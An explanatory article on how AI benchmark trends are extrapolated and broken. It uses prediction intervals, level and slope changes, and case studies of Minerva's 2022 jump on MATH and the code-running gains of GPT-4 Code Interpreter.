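# How new techniques break extrapolated AI benchmark trends, and whether the breaks can be foreseen

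## How benchmark scores are extrapolated, and what a break in a trend is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. For example, a mathematics benchmark may contain several thousand competition problems with known answers, and a system's score is the share it gets right. People often forecast what AI will be able to do next by extrapolation, which means drawing a curve through past scores and continuing it. The extrapolation is mechanical if the forecaster uses no information about why the scores change.

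Extrapolation works as long as the causes of past progress keep operating at the same strength, but sometimes they do not. In 2022, for example, scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH far exceeded what forecasters in a contest had expected a year earlier. A break is a change in the process that produces the scores, so that a curve fitted to earlier scores no longer describes later ones.

Governments, AI companies and funders rely partly on such forecasts to time safety measures, legislation and research budgets, so an unforeseen break can leave their plans late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises planners to decide in advance which observations should make them reassess, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project by itself.

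### From scores to a dated forecast

Forecasters usually care about the best systems, so they track the best score reached on a benchmark up to each date, called the state-of-the-art series. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as part of the frontier if no earlier model scored higher. Dropping all other models leaves a series that can only rise or stay level and is short, often a dozen points or so. Each score also depends on the harness, meaning the prompts and tools given to the model and the number of attempts it is allowed. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the paper's simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one.

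Three curves are commonly used to extrapolate benchmark scores. A linear fit, y = a + bt, adds the same number of percentage points every year. This may be reasonable in the middle of the range, but the line eventually passes 100%.

A logistic fit, y = σ(at + b), avoids this. The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1. Scores rise slowly, then quickly, then flatten near the ceiling, which is called saturation. Taking the logit of the score, ln(y/(1 − y)), turns the curve into a straight line. On the logit scale, the step from 50% to 73% is the same size as the step from 73% to 88%.

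The third curve, the log-linear fit, suits quantities without a ceiling. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the quantity, so it assumes exponential growth with a constant doubling time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses it for its time horizon, the length of tasks (in human working time) that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. The fit in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses 12 frontier models and accounts for at least 96% of the variation. Linear and hyperbolic curves fitted badly, and METR judged that 12 points were too few for curves with more parameters. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) compares a sigmoid with METR's exponential, and the two curves diverge when extrapolated.

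Forecasters extend a fitted curve to predict a future score or the date a score will be reached. Pimpale and colleagues used a straight line to predict a model's Elo rating from its release date, then a logistic curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. The ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. They backtested the method by fitting it to earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones. The typical error for frontier models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a logistic curve fitted directly to dates. For January 2026, they forecast a score on SWE-bench Verified of 54% with a simple harness and 87% with the best harnesses. They warned that this forecast might be too low because the method did not account for the recent practice of using more computation on each answer.

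### A small example

A single number gives no idea of how far off it may be, so statisticians add a prediction interval. Chatfield (1998) defines it, in *Prediction Intervals*, as a pair of limits between which a future value should lie with a stated probability. (A confidence interval is different: it concerns a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the true slope of a line.) The usual recipe is the forecast plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. For a straight line fitted to n points, Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* gives

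ŷ ± t × √( MSE × (1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²) )

Here ŷ is the forecast at time x, and x̄ is the average of the past times xᵢ. MSE is the sum of the squared differences between the data and the fitted line, divided by n − 2. Inside the bracket, the 1 accounts for noise in the new observation, and 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term accounts for uncertainty about the line's slope and grows as x moves away from the data. The multiplier t comes from a standard table and is large when there are few points.

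Take an invented benchmark with one record score a year, in per cent:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20 | 26 | 29 | 36 | 39 |
| Fitted line | 20.4 | 25.2 | 30.0 | 34.8 | 39.6 |
| Miss | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.0 | +1.2 | −0.6 |

The fitted line rises by 4.8 points a year and reaches 44.4 in year six, which is the forecast. The squared differences between the scores and the line add up to 3.6. Five data points leave three degrees of freedom, so the mean squared error is 3.6/3 = 1.2. The standard error of the forecast is √(1.2 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.9)), or about 1.59. The t value for a 95% interval with three degrees of freedom is 3.18, so the prediction interval runs from about 39.3 to 49.5.

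Now suppose that a new technique found between years five and six adds 12 points, bringing the score to 56.4. The forecast misses by 12/1.59, or about 7.6 standard errors. Because the forecast is based on only five scores, the formula still gives a miss at least this large a probability of about one in 200.

This is a level shift, a one-time jump after which progress goes on at the old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate itself. Public-health researchers, who often ask whether a new policy altered a series of monthly figures, write both into one equation. In the notation of Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, slightly simplified, it is

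Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + εₜ

Yₜ is the score at time t, T is the time of the break, and Dₜ is 0 before the break and 1 after it. The old line is β₀ + β₁t, the level shift is β₂, the slope change is β₃, and εₜ is noise. A break can change the level, the slope, or both. Turner and colleagues extend the old line past T to estimate what would have happened without the break. That extended line is also the forecast that a mechanical extrapolation produces.

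In the example, T is year five, β₂ is 12 and β₃ is zero. If the rate of progress doubled instead, β₂ would be zero and β₃ would be 4.8. The score in year six would then be 49.2, just inside the interval, so there would be no reason to doubt the forecast. In year seven the score would be 58.8, above both the forecast of 49.2 and the upper limit of about 55. A slope change can therefore go unnoticed at first and still matter much more than a level change in the long run.

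Refitting the line as new scores arrive does not fully correct the forecasts. After the 12-point jump, a single straight line fitted to all six scores rises by 6.5 points a year, although the true rate is still 4.8. Its forecasts are too low for the next three years and too high after that. To separate the jump from the rate of progress, the forecaster needs the β₂ term and enough later scores to estimate it. The results can also depend on the statistical method. When Turner and colleagues ran six methods on 190 published series, pairs of methods disagreed about whether a change was statistically significant in 4 to 25% of cases. Half of those series had more than 40 data points, and few benchmark records are nearly that long.

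### Why the interval is too narrow

Every quantity in the interval formula comes from data gathered before the forecast. The interval covers noise around a stable process and some uncertainty about where the trend line lies, but the formula has no term for the chance that the process changes.

Economists have studied this problem longest. Ordinary forecasting assumes that the model represents the process well and that the process will stay much the same over the period ahead. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, examine what happens when the second assumption fails. Suppose a forecaster has found the exact equation that generated the past data, with long-run average θ₀, and this average moves to θ₀* at the moment of the forecast. From then on, the forecasts are off in the same direction, by θ₀* − θ₀ on average, until the forecaster changes the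 estimate. If every other parameter changes but θ₀ does not, the errors get larger but still average out to zero. A model that leaves out relevant variables fits the past worse, but as long as nothing shifts, it forecasts about as well as that fit would suggest. So a model that explains past scores better does not protect the forecaster against a shift in their long-run average.

The R-bloggers post *Prediction intervals too narrow* reports that, for one common family of methods, prediction intervals meant to contain 95% of later values contained only 71 to 87% of them. It names four sources of uncertainty: random error, the estimated parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process will continue as before. Most published intervals account for only the first. The regression formula above also accounts for the second, but not for the choice of model or a change in the process.

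Chatfield cites a statistician who compared ten economic models that used data up to 1980 to predict the price of oil in 1990. The forecasts differed widely, and none of the ten prediction intervals contained the actual price. By the statistician's estimate, an analyst who settled on one model would have reported only about a fifth of the total uncertainty.

Forecasts from straight-line trends are especially likely to look more precise than they are. In *Seeing into the Future*, Castle and Hendry forecast gross domestic product from 1990 to 2030 with two models. One assumed that the economy returns to a fixed trend after each shock, and the other that every shock has a permanent effect. The central forecasts were nearly the same, but the second model's intervals were far wider, and the difference grew further into the future. Outcomes up to 2016 stayed within the narrow intervals, so the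 wide ones were wider than necessary in this case, and simply choosing the widest interval is not the remedy. Chatfield notes that intervals widened to be realistic can become too wide to be of much practical use. Castle and Hendry add that no known method protects a forecast against a shift that happens after it is made, though some methods recover faster than others.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

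A single benchmark is poorly suited to studying breaks in a trend. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Every system may also score close to zero at first. The period in between can be too short to establish a trend, let alone a change in one.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, deals with this by joining benchmarks together. The method appears in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), and Epoch AI uses a version of it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its single capability score for each model. The central equation is

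score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where score(m, b) is the score that model m should get on benchmark b, and σ is the S-shaped function from before. C_m is the capability of the model and D_b the difficulty of the benchmark, both measured on the same scale. If they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index, but different slopes: 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 points of capability on the first and about 13 on the second.

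Joining the benchmarks depends on models that have been tested on more than one. Suppose models A and B were tested on an old benchmark, and B and C on a new one. B's two scores indicate how much harder the new benchmark is, so A and C can be compared even though they were never tested on the same one. In practice, one such model is not enough, because the slopes are also unknown. Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which gave them 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index has since grown to 41 benchmarks.

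The units are arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful. Adding the same number to every C and D doesn't change any predicted score, and neither does stretching the scale and shrinking the slopes to match. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Combining benchmarks into one scale produces a much longer series. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, while the much stronger o1 and o3 would both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Neither benchmark can separate both pairs of models, but a scale that includes easy and hard tests can. Capability on this scale has no ceiling, so a forecaster can extend a straight line through the frontier models without hitting 100%, as Ho and colleagues did up to October 2028. The fitting procedure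 does not use dates, so a bend in the series cannot come from an assumed growth curve.

A break in a trend can also come from how scores are measured and combined. A single number per model hides specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, scores higher on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability implies. Many of the scores also come from outside sources that did not use the same harness for every model. Joining results from different tests can cause problems too. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared the first version of METR's time horizon with its successor, 1.1. Across seven systems measured on both, the slope of the new values against the old was 1.206 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At the central estimate, two systems that differ by a factor of 2 on the old version differ by a factor of about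 2.3 on the new one. A forecaster who continued the old series with uncorrected new values would see progress speed up at the join even if the models had kept improving at the same rate.

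## Step-by-step answers and voting: the 2022 jump on the MATH benchmark

The best published score on MATH was 6.9% in March 2021 and 50.3% at the end of June 2022. Forecasters in a prize contest had expected 12.7%. The new score came from Minerva, a Google language model whose developers published enough detail to explain most of the gain.

### The benchmark and the contest

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, with 5,000 set aside for testing. Each problem has one final answer, such as a fraction, and a program checks submitted answers against it. The researchers also gave six university students an hour to solve 20 of the problems, calculating by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International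 Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

Language models did far worse, and making them larger hardly helped. A version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 5.4%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. The two GPT-2 scores give the same estimate. A 15-fold increase in size added 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the remaining 33 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases from 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers called this impractical and concluded that large gains would need new algorithms.

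In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a co-creator of MATH, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions. Participants predicted the best score on four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; Something Something v2, a test of video recognition; and an adversarial version of CIFAR-10, which measures how well a system recognises images altered to mislead it. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool spread over the four dates, with more money on the later ones.

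Forecasters entered a probability distribution for each question, and Hypermind scored them with a rule that rewards honest probabilities. However, its interface capped the standard deviation, at a limit that varied by question, and did not let forecasters add a long upper tail. A forecaster who thought a score would probably be low but might be very high could not easily express this.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
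|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The other two results were near the edges of the forecast distributions, but the forecasters had given such scores a reasonable chance. On the logit scale, the MATH score rose about four times as much as they had expected.

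The two large misses happened in different ways. On MMLU, several models raised the record in turn. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022) lists a score of 60.0% for DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021, already above the forecast for June 2022, and 67.5% for its successor Chinchilla in March 2022. Steinhardt attributes the rise to better training, more computation and perhaps better data.

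The whole rise on MATH came in one step, when Google released Minerva's result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasting question resolved. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Minerva, gives 6.9% as the best previously published score. If Google had released the result a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high.

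The published record was also below what existing models could score. Lewkowycz and colleagues ran OpenAI's davinci-002, a general model that anyone could use, under the same conditions as Minerva. It scored 19.1%, also well above the forecast.

### Writing out the steps

Minerva's developers combined a large model, further training on mathematical text, worked examples in the prompt, and a vote among many answers. Other Google researchers had published the last two techniques earlier in 2022.

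A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does a limited amount of computation for each. If it has to answer immediately, it must solve the whole problem within a few tokens. A chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes before its answer, spreads the work over many tokens. Each line also becomes part of the model's input for the next, so the model can build on its intermediate results.

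Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to write out their reasoning without any new training. They started the prompt with a few solved problems that included the reasoning, and the model continued in the same style. One test question asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the solved problems gave only answers. With the reasoning included, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Adding the reasoning more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems.

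To test whether the gain came only from extra computation, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots before the answer in place of the reasoning. This did about as well as answering directly. Writing the reasoning after the answer didn't help either, which suggests that the models used the steps to reach their answers. Writing only an equation helped on problems with one or two steps but not much on GSM8K, where the problems are harder to translate into equations.

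The technique helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and often did worse than when they answered directly. This explains why accuracy on MATH fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when Hendrycks and colleagues tried step-by-step answers the year before with GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. They suspected that one early mistake made the rest of a solution go wrong. They also tested GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, but the solved problems in its prompt showed only final answers because full solutions took up too much space. The published evidence on MATH in 2021 therefore counted against written steps, but it came from a model far too small to benefit from them.

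A moderate improvement in the reliability of single steps can produce a large jump in the share of correct answers. Suppose a solution has five steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes 17% of such solutions (0.7⁵). At 95% per step, it completes 77%. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one.

### Voting among many answers

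Normally a model under test gives one answer per problem, choosing the most probable token each time. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, instead let the model choose tokens with some randomness and had it solve every problem 40 times. They then submitted the most common final answer. In symbols, from m sampled answers a₁, …, aₘ, majority voting selects the answer a that maximises

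Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if sample i ended in the answer a, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning in each sample helps to produce an answer but doesn't count in the vote. On GSM8K, voting raised the score of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Voting works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and usually very few right answers. Different lines of reasoning that are correct end in the same place, while mistakes tend to scatter. Take two invented problems. On problem A, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over six wrong answers, at 10% each. On problem B it is right 20% of the time, but it falls for one tempting wrong answer 50% of the time, and three others share the remaining 30%. If ties are broken at random, the chances of submitting the right answer are as follows:

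| | One sample | Vote among 5 | Vote among 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 40% | 60% | over 99% |
| Problem B | 20% | 16% | under 1% |
| Average | 30% | 38% | about 50% |

With 64 samples on problem A, the right answer gets about 26 votes on average and each wrong one about 6, so the right answer almost always wins. On problem B, the tempting mistake gets about 32 votes and the right answer about 13, so voting makes the result worse. Accuracy over a whole benchmark therefore rises if the right answer is often the most common one without being the majority. It stops rising once there are enough samples to identify the most common answer on nearly every problem. For Minerva on MATH, 64 samples gave 97% of the accuracy reached with very many samples.

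Voting only works when the right answer gets the most votes, which may also be why weak models gained less from it. On GSM8K, voting added 3.2 points to the score of UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model that started at 4.1%, and 17.9 points to PaLM's.

An alternative to voting is to choose the solution to which the model assigns the highest probability. Lewkowycz and colleagues tried this with the 62-billion-parameter Minerva, and it scored 23.8% on MATH, compared with 42.0% for voting. A single random sample scored 21.8%, and the usual single answer, generated without randomness, scored 26.5%. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions, so those probabilities were little help in choosing between them.

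Even voting failed to select many of the correct answers the model produced. The same Minerva model got the right answer at least once in 256 attempts on 84.5% of the problems, while voting scored 43.4%. Some of those right answers were lucky, but Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the model reached the right answer by valid reasoning on more than 68% of the problems.

### Mathematical text with the formulas left in

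Minerva began as PaLM, which Google had trained in three sizes on general text. Lewkowycz and colleagues continued the training on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical material, about half from web pages and half from scientific preprints. They mixed in a small share of PaLM's original data.

Programs that collect web text for training usually remove the code that formats a page, and often the formulas with it. The model is then trained on explanations that are missing their mathematics. The Minerva team searched for pages that contained code for displaying formulas and extracted the formulas in LaTeX, the typesetting notation that mathematicians use and that MATH problems are written in. The method worked for about 80% of the documents.

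An earlier result had suggested that training on the right text could help more than using a bigger model. Hendrycks and colleagues had built a training set of exercises, many with worked solutions. After training on it, their smallest GPT-2 scored slightly higher on MATH than a GPT-3 model 130 times its size that had not seen the exercises, though both scores were low (5.4% and 5.2%).

Minerva's gain was much larger, and it did not come from training on MATH's own practice problems. Training the 8-billion-parameter Minerva on those problems left its score flat or slightly lower, at about 13%. The same training raised the original PaLM of that size from 1.5% to only 5.6%, far below the 14.1% that Minerva had reached without it.

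Some MATH problems do exist online, but memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for a rise of over 40 points. Lewkowycz and colleagues ran two small checks for test problems in the training text. They searched the web data for the 100 problems on which the model was both correct and most consistent, and found none. They also reworded 20 solved problems or changed their numbers, and the model was not clearly more accurate on the original versions.

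### How much each part added

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested PaLM and Minerva at every size, which makes it possible to separate most of the ingredients:

| Parameters | PaLM, one answer | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The record rose by 43.4 points. Moving from the old record to the largest PaLM model accounts for 1.9 points, the mathematical training for 24.8 and voting for 16.7. The split depends partly on the order in which these changes are added, because they reinforce each other. The same kind of training added only 12.6 points to the smallest PaLM model, and nobody reported how voting would have affected PaLM's score on MATH without the mathematical training.

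Going from 62 to 540 billion parameters added 6.9 points with voting and 6.0 without it. The gain might have been larger if the largest model had received as much extra training as the others. It was trained on 26 billion extra tokens, compared with 109 billion for the 62-billion-parameter model. Even that smaller model, with voting, would have exceeded the forecast by 31 points, so the surprise did not depend on Google's largest model.

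Chain-of-thought prompting has no column because all of Minerva's tests used it. The best available evidence of its effect comes from other benchmarks, where Steinhardt estimated the effect for PaLM at about 40 points on GSM8K and between 5 and 25 on other tasks. Written steps alone were not enough for a high score on MATH, where the largest PaLM scored only 8.8%. But Minerva's training text and voting probably both depended on written steps, because the text taught Minerva to write mathematical arguments and voting needs varied attempts that can reach the same answer.

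Extending the 2021 size trend to 540 billion parameters gives a predicted score of about 10%, close to PaLM's 8.8%. The agreement is partly luck, because the smaller PaLM models score well below the trend line, and the line is based on GPT-2 models that had trained on mathematical exercises. Minerva was the same size as PaLM and scored 33.6% with one answer per problem. The extrapolation failed because it accounted only for changes in size.

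Generous marking explains little of the jump. The grading program accepted algebraically equivalent answers, such as 1/√3 and √3/3, which added about one point. It checked only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning could still be marked correct. From a sample of solutions by the 62-billion-parameter model, the researchers estimated that 8% of its correct answers had faulty reasoning, rising to 30% on the hardest problems. Discounting 8% of correct answers would lower Minerva's score from 50.3% to about 46%.

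Voting is harder to classify. It changes how many attempts a model makes without changing the model, so one could attribute its 16.7-point gain to a change in the test procedure. Entrants in the contest had to forecast the highest score that any eligible model would achieve. The rules let models work through a problem before answering and allowed any training that did not use the test set. Minerva broke the forecast even with a single answer per problem, as the forecasters had considered any score above 20% extremely unlikely.

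### Were the forecasters careless?

Steinhardt considered whether such a large miss reflected the contest more than AI itself. With 60 to 70 participants per benchmark, the average payout was about $20 per question, which is little reward for careful research. The interface kept probability distributions narrow, and Hypermind's participants may have been more used to geopolitics than to machine learning.

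Eli Lifland's forecasts suggest that these problems were not the main cause. Lifland, who ranked first on another forecasting platform, took part in the contest and published his predictions. He expected slower progress on MATH than the other participants. His distribution for 2022 was narrower than the maximum the interface allowed, so the cap had not constrained its overall width. He later thought it 90% likely that, even with complete freedom to shape his forecast, the actual result of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. He was less sure about MMLU, where he saw a 40% chance that wider limits would have brought the result inside his 90% interval. The interface may therefore explain some of the miss on MMLU, but very little of the miss on MATH.

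Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast by Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI. They used software that allowed distributions of any shape. They gave roughly a one-in-four chance that the record MATH score would be above 50.3% in 2026, and Minerva reached that score four years earlier. Lifland was a member of Samotsvety, so the two forecasts are not fully independent.

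Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the contest's participants. Their prediction of 52% for 2025 surprised him, and he wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%. He believed that most machine-learning researchers would have guessed even lower, though he had no recorded forecasts from them. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Later, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that basically every frontier model had reached gold-medal level at the latest International Mathematical Olympiad.

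The forecasters were therefore probably not careless in centring their forecasts far below 50%, but they may have been too confident. In 2021 they had results from only two families of models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and no successful test of written steps. Two or three early scores near zero are too few to establish a trend, and they are weak evidence of what a model would score once someone had worked seriously on the problem.

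The AI researcher Owain Evans made this objection after the result was known, and acknowledged that he had made no prediction in advance. He argued that even a score of 80% should have had more than a 5% chance. He added that mathematics scores may be especially prone to jumps, because a model that masters basic arithmetic or algebra can suddenly attempt many more problems. He proposed looking at how quickly scores had risen on other benchmarks after their release, rather than at a trend on MATH itself.

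Lifland largely accepted the criticism. In his *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), he wrote that he had given too little weight to how quickly models tend to beat new language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, for example, models had overtaken humans in about a year and a half. He also thought he had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 drew attention to language models.

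Such a comparison would have justified a much wider interval than the forecasters gave, although it would not have pointed to a score of 50%, and a few famous cases of rapid progress are a biased sample. Evans's own example was LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The best score on it had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release.

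## Letting models run code: gains on mathematics benchmarks and the rules on calculators

Minerva did all its calculations in text, and its two most common kinds of mistake were faulty reasoning and miscalculation. A model can avoid most miscalculations by writing a program and having a computer run it. In August 2023 this technique, combined with voting, scored 84.3% on MATH, though whether that counted as a new record depended on a rule about calculators.

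### From written steps to a program

*PAL*, short for program-aided language models (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), made a small change to chain-of-thought prompting. The solved problems in the prompt showed their steps as Python code and left out the final answers. The model wrote a program in the same style for each new problem, and a Python interpreter ran it once to produce the answer.

One of their examples concerns a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and then gets 6 unsold loaves back from a shop. The question is how many loaves are left. A program for it could be:

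```
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold + returned
```

The output is 74. If the bakery had baked 5,812,407 loaves, a model working in text would have to subtract from a seven-digit number and might well make a mistake, while only the first line of the program would change.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) published almost the same method in the same month, in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. Working in text is also error-prone when a calculation must be repeated many times. One of their problems needs 50 rounds of the same calculation, and a single slip makes the result wrong. A program can do all 50 rounds with a short loop.

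Running the code does not correct a misunderstanding, however. When a model answered the bakery question in ordinary text, it subtracted the 6 returned loaves instead of adding them and got 62. A program with the same mistake would also output 62. Chen and colleagues read 198 answers their method gave to questions about financial reports that had been marked wrong. In 47% of them the program used the wrong figures, in 33% it combined the right figures wrongly, and in 15% it did both. They thought the remaining 5% were correct.

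### Why a calculator helped so little

Researchers had already tried giving models a calculator. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced GSM8K, trained a model to put special marks around its calculations. A program then evaluated each marked expression and overwrote the number after the equals sign. Wei and colleagues instead corrected the equations in finished chains of thought and carried each corrected result into the later steps. This raised PaLM's score on GSM8K only from 56.9% to 58.6%.

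Chen and colleagues used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, to compare a calculator with a full program. SVAMP contains simple word problems, and AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra questions.

| Codex, one answer per problem | GSM8K | SVAMP | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 19.7% | 69.9% | 29.5% |
| Written steps | 63.1% | 76.4% | 45.3% |
| Written steps and calculator | 65.4% | 77.0% | 45.3% |
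| Program | 71.6% | 85.2% | 54.1% |

A calculator helps only if the rest of the solution is right, and it often was not. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong answers by LaMDA, another Google model. Only 8% were correct apart from a calculation error, such as 3 × 25 × 8 = 300. Another 34% contained both a calculation error and another mistake. The calculator also missed calculations that the model had not written in the expected form, and Chen and colleagues consider this the main reason for its poor results.

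Besides doing arithmetic correctly, a program can store each result under a name for later use, repeat steps, and call software that solves equations. On AQuA, programs outperformed written steps most on problems that involved equations, repetition or counting combinations. On plain arithmetic, the two methods did about equally well.

Writing a program also preserves the benefit of chain of thought, because the model still works in steps. When Chen and colleagues had Codex write a single equation for the computer to solve, it scored 45.8% on GSM8K, well below its score when it wrote out the steps without a computer. Descriptive variable names also helped, as programs with names like a, b and c scored only 60.2%.

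The size of the gain also depends on the numbers in the benchmark. About half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so there is little difficult arithmetic for a program to take over. Gao and colleagues made a harder version by replacing one number in each problem with a random one of up to seven digits. Using programs raised Codex's score from 65.6% to 72.0% on the original problems and from 23.1% to 61.2% on the harder version. In 16 of 25 cases the researchers examined, the model's written reasoning was nearly the same for both versions, so the large numbers had mostly caused errors in calculation rather than in understanding the problem.

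Voting and code partly correct the same mistakes. With a vote among 40 answers, Codex scored 78.0% on GSM8K using written steps and 80.0% using programs, so the advantage of programs shrank from 8.5 points to 2. On FinQA, a set of questions about company finances in which figures often run into the millions, the advantage remained large even with voting. Codex scored 44.4% using written steps and 68.1% using programs.

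### GPT-4 Code Interpreter

Both of the 2022 methods ran the program only after the model had finished writing. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 Code Interpreter, a version of GPT-4 that could run code several times within one answer and read the output each time. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this version on MATH, where it scored 69.7% with one answer per problem, compared with 42.2% for GPT-4.

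The two models may have differed in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of code. Zhou and colleagues therefore varied how much code the same model could use. Accuracy was 6.9 points higher with one block of code than with none, and higher still with no limit. A model that gets an error message or an implausible result partway through can change its approach, which it cannot do if the program runs only at the end.

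They then asked the model to verify each answer with code. If the check failed, the model revised its solution and checked again. This raised the score to 73.5%. Checking answers in words instead gave 69.3%, slightly worse than no check, so checking helped only when the model ran code.

Finally, the researchers took 16 solutions to each problem and held a weighted vote. Each candidate answer a received the score

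Score(a) = Σᵥ wᵥ n(a, v)

Here v is the result of the model's own check (true, uncertain or false), and n(a, v) is the number of solutions that ended in the answer a with that result. The weight wᵥ is largest for "true" and smallest for "false". With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, for example, three solutions that passed the check have a total weight of 3, more than the 1.2 of six that failed. About 96% of the answers that passed were correct, so the checks were a useful guide. The weighted vote raised the score to 84.3%, of which voting contributed 10.8 points and self-checking 3.9.

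### Did the score count?

The contests from which MATH takes its problems forbid calculators. In December 2021, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict what the record would be at the start of 2025. A comment posted below the question in early 2022 specified that results obtained with calculators or scripts would not count.

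In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, published that April, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against rapid progress. One of their seven milestones was a score above 90% on MATH without calculators or software that runs scripts. They quoted Hendrycks, the benchmark's lead author, as saying that with such software "cleverness is rarely needed".

The rule was more than a year old when the 84.3% score appeared, but it was easy to miss. In an online discussion of AI forecasts, one commenter presented the score as the latest result on MATH, and another saw nothing in the text of the Metaculus question that excluded it. Dan H, evidently Hendrycks, replied with the 2022 comment but acknowledged that another Metaculus question might not include the restriction.

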